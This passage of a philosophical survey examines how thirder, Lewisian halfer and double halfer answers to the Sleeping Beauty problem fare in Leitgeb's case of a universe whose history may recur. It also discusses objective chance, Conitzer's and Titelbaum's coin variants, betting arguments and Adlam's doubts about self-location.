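The second step bears on the worry that nobody in Leitgeb's universe has ever been in Beauty's position on Sunday. Some thirders calculate Beauty's credence on waking from her credence on Sunday, which they cannot do if she did not exist then. Jäger regards this as a defect in their methods, since there must be something rational for a newly created Beauty to believe. The third step seems safe, because dying may matter a great deal to Beauty without being evidence about the coin. The fifth step assumes there is no reason to expect a sudden change at infinity. A thirder who distrusts infinite limits can therefore stop at near-certainty.

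The inference fails when there would be equally many observers on both hypotheses. Suppose Beauty is deciding whether she is reincarnated in every century or each century contains a different person, who lives only once. Jäger compares this with a version of the original problem in which, on heads, the researchers wake a second person on Tuesday, with experiences and memories just like Beauty's. There are then two wakings whether the coin lands heads or tails. Thirders usually base their answer on the number of such wakings, regardless of who has them, so they should answer 1/2. Jäger concludes that we probably have no such evidence for our own reincarnation, because our beliefs about how many conscious beings there are hardly depend on whether people are reincarnated.

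This limit does not help most thirders against Leitgeb, because his two models differ in how many people share one's situation. It would help if the one-history universe were infinite in space and varied enough to contain infinitely many exact duplicates of everyone, but the case excludes that by assumption.

Jäger's comparison creates a new problem for a thirder who relies on personal identity. Jäger sees no good way to defend 1/3 in the version with the second person, but minimising one's own total inaccuracy gives that answer, because Beauty herself wakes once on heads and twice on tails. By the same reasoning, she should become certain that she is reincarnated in every century, even if the alternative contains just as many people. A thirder who aims to minimise her own total inaccuracy in order to avoid certainty about cosmology could end up certain of a theory of personal identity instead.

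### Objective chance

Wilson's proposal comes from a similar dispute about the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics. In the case Builes calls Quantum Measurement, you are about to measure a particle's spin, and the chances of "up" and "down" are equal. On the many-worlds theory, the universe divides and you have two successors, one who sees "up" and one who sees "down". On a rival theory, you have one successor, who sees one result by chance. You start with credence 1/2 in each theory.

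After the measurement you might be in any of three positions, two of which belong to the many-worlds theory. In *Confirmation in a Branching World*, Bradley argued that a thirder should therefore become more confident of many worlds, whichever result she sees. Since such branching would happen all the time, she would soon have overwhelming evidence for the theory without doing any physics.

There is also a cruder argument for many worlds. The theory guarantees that someone sees "up", while on the rival theory the probability is only 1/2, so seeing "up" seems to favour many worlds. Bradley (2012), in *Four Problems about Self-Locating Belief*, answers that what you learn is that "up" occurred on your own branch. That has probability 1/2 on both theories, because on the many-worlds theory you could just as easily have been on the other branch. Wilson (2014), in *Everettian Confirmation and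 Sleeping Beauty*, accepts the core of this answer, but denies that the earlier argument commits thirders to favouring many worlds.

Wilson points out that a chance event determines how often Beauty wakes, but not which theory of quantum mechanics is true. His argument for the thirder's position is a version of Elga's. Given that it is Monday, Beauty's credence in heads should match the coin's known chance of 1/2, and any credence she gives to Tuesday then brings her overall credence in heads below 1/2. This reasoning requires a known chance, so it does not apply to theories of quantum mechanics.

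In *Everettian Confirmation and Sleeping Beauty*, a reply to Wilson, Bradley (2014) objects that chance doesn't make this difference. Chance explains why Beauty's credence is 1/2 on Sunday. Thirders and halfers disagree about whether that credence should change when she wakes, and where the 1/2 came from seems irrelevant to that.

Bradley replaces the coin with the number of stars that will be visible on Monday night. Beauty thinks odd and even are equally likely, and the researchers will wake her once if the number is odd and twice if it is even. Wilson's view seems to require an answer of 1/3 with the coin and 1/2 with the stars, a difference Bradley finds inexplicable. If Beauty answers 1/2 and then conditionalises on its being Monday, she becomes more confident that the number of stars is odd. This is as strange as the Lewisian halfer's claim that the day is evidence about a future coin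 toss.

Wilson had considered a similar case in which the number of wakings depends on whether Fermat's last theorem is true. He noted that the long-run frequency argument does not apply there because a theorem cannot be true in some runs of the experiment and false in others. Bradley's example avoids this difficulty because the number of stars can vary from night to night.

Bradley also reverses the challenge by imagining that God flips a fair coin to decide which theory of quantum mechanics will be true. Wilson's argument would then apply, and a thirder would have to favour many worlds after all.

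Leitgeb's original case has the same structure as this last example, with a quantum event in place of God's coin, so Wilson's proposal does not help a thirder answer it. She also cannot easily object that the quantum event is already over, since Bradley reports that he and Wilson, like Elga, think the timing of the toss makes no difference.

The proposal can help only with the extension of the argument to models that no chance event selected. This would still be useful because real cosmologists usually compare theories without supposing that a chance event selected one. But the proposal would make the thirder's credence depend on a strange kind of information. Suppose she has credence 1/2 in recurrence and believes that no chance event was involved. She then learns that a quantum event selected the model, with a chance of 1/2 for each. She has learned nothing about which model it selected,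 yet she would have to become certain that history repeats.

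## How the halfer views fare in the same case

Leitgeb's argument supports a rival view only if that view does better with the same two models. Both halfer views do at first. Someone who knows only the two models and the chances has learned nothing that rules out either model, so halfers leave her credence in recurrence at 1/2, however many cycles recurrence would involve.

Bostrom describes a real case where this matters. When he wrote, cosmologists were measuring the universe's energy density to find out whether the universe is finite or infinite. An infinite universe almost certainly contains infinitely many people in exactly your situation. A thirder should therefore already be certain that the universe is infinite, and should remain certain even if two centuries of measurements pointed the other way. Bostrom counts avoiding this bias towards large populations as an advantage of answering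 1/2.

### The Lewisian halfer in the first cycle

The halfer views come apart when the observer learns that she is in the first cycle. Suppose that recurrence means n cycles. A Lewisian halfer gives 1/2 to the one-history model and divides the other 1/2 equally, so each cycle gets 1/(2n). Learning that this is the first cycle rules out all the later ones. What remains is 1/2 for the one-history model and 1/(2n) for the first cycle of a recurring universe, and rescaling gives:

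credence in the one-history model = (1/2) / (1/2 + 1/(2n)) = n / (n + 1)

With 1,000 cycles this is 1000/1001. With infinitely many, each cycle had credence 0 to begin with, so she becomes certain that history happens only once. The thirder has the same extreme credence in the opposite model before learning which cycle this is.

| View | Credence in recurrence at first | After learning that this is the first cycle |
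|---|---|---|
| Thirder | n/(n + 1) | 1/2 |
| Lewisian halfer | 1/2 | 1/(n + 1) |
| Double halfer | 1/2 | 1/2 |

A low prior protects neither the thirder nor the Lewisian halfer. Suppose the halfer starts with a credence of one in a million in the one-history model, and recurrence means a billion cycles. Learning that she is in the first cycle raises that credence to about 0.999. If the quantum event won't happen until the end of the first expansion, she is almost certain of a future result with a one-in-a-million chance.

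Bostrom's Beauty the High Roller example shows how Beauty would act on such a credence. On Monday, she is offered a bet on ten tosses of a fair coin. She wins $1,000 if all ten land heads, which has a chance of 1/1,024, and otherwise loses $100,000. If she loses, the researchers will wake her on about a million further days, erasing her memory each time. By Lewis's reasoning, learning that it is Monday should make her at least 99.8% confident that all ten will land heads, so she should take the bet, which Bostrom thinks would be crazy.

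The thirder's near-certainty arises in the original case, but the Lewisian halfer's problem depends on her discovering that she is in the first cycle. If history repeats exactly, she cannot discover this, because whatever convinced her would also convince her counterparts in all the later cycles. The case has to be changed, perhaps by adding a message that appears only in the first cycle. Even in the original case, though, her credence in the one-history model conditional on this being the first cycle is already n/(n + 1).

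### The case for the double halfer

The double halfer's credence in recurrence stays at 1/2 when she learns that this is the first cycle, because the news is compatible with both cosmological models. Bostrom reaches this result with a hybrid model, which distinguishes five moments in the original problem instead of three. If the coin lands heads, there is one moment on Monday before Beauty learns what day it is and one after. If it lands tails, there are two such moments on Monday and one on Tuesday. Before she learns the day, her credence in heads given that it is Monday is 2/3, as Lewis says. But that conditional credence applies only to the moments before she learns the day. Afterwards, she knows that she is at one of the other two Monday moments, to which she had given credence 0, so she is free to answer 1/2.

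The two kinds of halfer therefore agree about Leitgeb's original case. Both assign recurrence a probability of 1/2, and both assign the one-history model n/(n + 1) on the supposition that this is the first cycle. They disagree only about what the observer should believe if she actually learned that this is the first cycle.

The hybrid model also gives a different answer when several experiments really take place. If Beauty goes through the experiment twice, without knowing which week it is, her credence that this week's coin landed heads is 5/12, and with many repetitions it approaches 1/3. In cosmology, this brings back much of Leitgeb's conclusion. Suppose there are ten universes, each with an even chance of recurring a vast number of times, and everyone in them is in the same situation. Almost everyone lives in a recurring universe unless all ten happen only once, which has a chance of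 1/1,024, so a double halfer should be about 99.9% confident that her own universe recurs. This is easier to accept than the thirder's conclusion about a single universe, because the question is partly which of the ten universes she is in.

Builes defends the double halfer by appealing to Time-Slice Rationality, the view that what you should believe now does not depend directly on what you believe at other times. On this view, you have no more reason to defer to your own past or future beliefs than to a stranger's, so you should care only about the accuracy of your present beliefs. If you do not know which moment is the present one, your best estimate of their inaccuracy is an average over all the moments that might be the present. Builes compares this to choosing between two societies without knowing who you would be in either. Someone who cares only about her own welfare will prefer a society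 of two people with 25 units of welfare each to one of three people with 10, 20 and 30, because the average is higher although the total is lower. Averaging takes no account of personal identity, so this defence avoids the trouble that identity causes for thirders.

It also answers the complaint that double halfers violate conditionalisation, since that complaint compares Beauty's credences at two different times. Builes considers whether a rule about single moments could revive the complaint. The rule might be that Beauty should always conditionalise one fixed set of prior credences on all her present evidence. This would match ordinary conditionalisation if her evidence only grew, but Bostrom notes that she loses some when she hears the day. Titelbaum's formal framework allows for this loss and still makes her credence in heads rise, but it relies on a principle linking different times,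 which Builes rejects. None of this removes the double halfer's conditional credence of n/(n + 1), because she has it at a single moment.

### Conitzer's two coins

Conitzer argues against the Halfer Rule, the most developed version of double halfing, with a case in which Beauty always wakes on both days. The researchers toss two fair coins on Sunday. They show her the first on Monday and the second on Tuesday, and she cannot tell the coins or the days apart. The question is how confident she should be, when she wakes and sees heads, that the two coins landed the same way.

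The Halfer Rule gives Beauty a credence of 1/3 that the coins match, although the obvious answer is 1/2. Under the rule, she eliminates only the worlds that her evidence excludes. Of the four equally likely results, seeing heads excludes only tails-tails. The other three each get 1/3, and the coins match only in heads-heads. By symmetry, her credence is also 1/3 if she sees tails. She therefore knows on Sunday that her credence will fall from 1/2 to 1/3 on both days, whatever she sees. If the researchers then tell her which day it is, only two worlds remain and her credence returns to 1/2. She knows this in advance too, and she neither sleeps nor forgets anything between seeing the coin and learning the day. A thirder counts wakings at which Beauty sees heads. Two of the four are in the heads-heads world, so the thirder's answer is 1/2 throughout.

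The same flaw matters in cosmology if the cycles differ. Suppose each cycle is an independent trial with a small chance q of containing someone with exactly your evidence. On the one-history model, the probability that anyone has that evidence is q. With n cycles it is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ, which is close to nq when nq is small. The Halfer Rule therefore multiplies the odds on recurrence by almost n, as the thirder does. With 1,000 cycles, equal priors and a q of one in a million, both views give recurrence a probability of about 0.999. The Halfer Rule avoids Leitgeb's conclusion only because his cycles are exact copies.

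Conitzer considers another way to generalise halfing, in which Beauty treats her present waking as randomly selected from all her wakings in the actual world. She is then certain to see heads in the heads-heads world and has a 1/2 chance of seeing heads in each of the two mixed worlds, so when she sees heads, her credence in heads-heads is 1/2, which is the right answer. With varied cycles, your evidence is also equally likely on both models, so your credence in recurrence stays at 1/2. But if Beauty learns the day as soon as she wakes, the same method makes "Monday" twice as likely on heads as on tails, so her credence in heads is 2/3. In the first cycle, it gives the one-history model a credence of n/(n + 1), which is the same problem the Lewisian halfer has. Conitzer adds that, in a case due to John Pittard, the method can lead two people with the same information to different credences.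 He concludes that any general halfer rule will probably have some unintuitive consequence.

### Titelbaum's second coin

In Titelbaum's objection, the researchers toss another fair coin on Tuesday, and double halfers end up with a credence of 5/8 that today's coin will land heads. With n tails wakings and a toss each day, this credence is 1/2 + (n − 1)/(4n), which rises towards 3/4 as n grows.

Builes replies that a double halfer who starts from Time-Slice Rationality never set out to match credences to chances. "Today's coin will land heads" is also a self-locating proposition, and Builes thinks an odd credence in it should not embarrass her much. She can still consistently criticise thirders over recurrence, because that is an uncentred matter. But she must then accept that someone about to toss a fair coin should expect heads.

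Pust argues in *No Double-Halfer Embarrassment* that known chances do not settle the question. Beauty knows that today's toss is fair, which suggests 1/2 for heads. She also knows the chances for the whole experiment, which are 1/2 that she is awake for only one toss and it lands heads, 1/4 that she is awake for one head and one tail, and 1/4 that she is awake for no heads. If she is equally likely to be at either toss in the second situation, these chances support the double halfer's 5/8. Normally one should rely on the more specific information, but one set of chances describes a toss and the other an experiment, so neither is more specific. Pust concludes that each set undermines the other.

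Ackermans (2025) replies in *A double-halfer embarrassment* that the second calculation assumes Beauty should give Monday's coin a 1/2 chance of heads after she wakes, which thirders deny. According to the argument about dreams, waking is evidence against heads on Monday, so thirders have a reason to trust the chance of today's toss but not the chance of Monday's. Double halfers need a reason to do the opposite, and Ackermans finds none. Leitgeb's case has no obvious counterpart to the dreamer, because nobody sleeps through a second cycle on the one-history model.

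### Forced memory loss

Schwarz (2025), in *Sleeping Beauty and the Demands of Non-ideal Rationality*, defends 1/2 differently, by asking which change of belief would make Beauty's new beliefs most accurate, judged by her Sunday credences. If she could ignore the threat to her memory, she should wake up certain that it is Monday, with credence 1/2 in heads. But if the coin lands tails, the researchers will reset her mind and she will have the same beliefs on Tuesday, when that certainty would be badly wrong. Schwarz argues that she should average the accuracy of the two tails wakings, which makes the best credences 1/2 in heads and 3/4 in Monday. By the same standard, she should raise her credence in heads to 2/3 when she learns that it is Monday, so the defence supports Lewis and not the double halfer.

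Schwarz agrees with thirders that Beauty's present evidence, taken alone, supports heads only to degree 1/3. But he thinks that what she should believe also depends on her earlier beliefs, and Builes rejects that dependence.

The defence does not apply to Leitgeb's case, because it requires an earlier self with a settled credence and a known location, and nobody there has one. A person in any cycle does have a self from the day before, but that self was just as unsure which cycle it was. Since nothing resets her memory, sound updating only carries forward whatever credence she already had in recurrence, and cannot determine what that credence should have been.

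A case in one of Schwarz's footnotes may also apply. A machine will scan and destroy the body of a man called Fred, then rebuild it on one moon if a coin lands heads, or on each of two moons if it lands tails. Beauty exists on Tuesday even if the coin lands heads, so waking up rules out a possibility for her. Fred does not exist on the second moon if the coin lands heads, and Schwarz suggests that Fred's evidence therefore arguably supports 1/2. The one-history model has no second cycle, so Leitgeb's observer resembles Fred more than Beauty. Someone could then answer 1/3 for Beauty and 1/2 for recurrence. But if Fred divides his credence in tails equally between the moons, learning that he is on the first should raise his credence in heads to 2/3. With n cycles instead of two moons, the figure becomes n/(n + 1).

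### Betting

Christopher Hitchcock argued for 1/3 from the odds at which Beauty should bet. In reply, Bradley and Leitgeb deny in *When Betting Odds and Credences Come Apart* that her credences should follow her fair betting odds. Bostrom gives an example where the two differ. You are 90% confident that a certain digit of π is not 7, and someone offers you an even one-dollar bet that it isn't. If the digit is 7, however, you must make the same bet a hundred times. You should refuse, but you have no reason to change your credence. In a recurring universe, likewise, any bet on recurrence is repeated in every cycle, so the total winnings are a poor guide to what each person should believe.

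In *Diachronic Dutch books and sleeping beauty*, Draper and Pust (2008) find Bradley and Leitgeb's criticism unconvincing, but they have other doubts about Hitchcock's argument and offer a new betting argument for 1/3. As Conitzer describes it, a Lewisian halfer buys one bet on Sunday and another after learning that it is Monday. For example, she might stake $12 on tails at even odds on Sunday, then accept a bet on Monday that wins $9 on heads and loses $15 on tails. She considers each bet fair or better when she makes it, yet she loses $3 however the coin lands. A double halfer would refuse the second bet. The argument has no direct counterpart in Leitgeb's case, which has no Sunday on which to place the first bet.

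### Whether rationality fixes these credences at all

Thirders who follow Elga and halfers who follow Lewis both divide their credence in recurrence equally among the cycles. Adlam (2024), in *Against Self-Location*, argues that nothing requires them to. When you wake up without knowing the time, a process in your body has determined how long you slept, and your credences can reflect what you know about that process. But no process places you in one cycle instead of another. Adlam holds that once all the facts about a world are settled, rationality does not dictate how to divide your credence among the people in it whom you might be.

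In *Questioning Self-Location*, Adlam considers whether practical success could settle the matter. In one example, seven duplicates of you wake up with different hair colours, and each bets on her own colour. Equal credences maximise their combined winnings. But if the red-haired duplicate will soon die, you might prefer a strategy that benefits only the other six, and you would then bet as if you could not be her. On Adlam's view, such credences reflect how much you care about each duplicate. One cannot simply appeal to a principle of indifference either. The way a die is thrown shows why someone who divides the results into "one" and "not one" should not give each 1/2, but there is no such process to examine for duplicates or cycles.

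Without equal division, both extreme results are permitted but not required. With an even prior, a thirder who keeps Elga's second step must still give equal credence to the one-history model and the first cycle, but she may give the later cycles as much or as little credence as she likes, so her credence in recurrence can be anything from 1/2 to 1. From the same prior, a Lewisian halfer who learns that this is the first cycle can also end up with any credence from 1/2 to 1 in the one-history model.

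Adlam thinks the double halfer is right about Sleeping Beauty, though only a footnote addresses the problem directly. If how one divides credence within a world is arbitrary, it should not affect one's credence in the world itself, and the safest method is to settle the credences in worlds first. This keeps the credence in recurrence at 1/2, but Adlam allows very wide freedom in dividing credence within a world. Dr. Evil, told that he has a perfect duplicate, could remain nearly certain that he is the original, and so could the duplicate. Anyone who agrees with Elga that this would be unreasonable has a reason to keep the restricted indifference principle.
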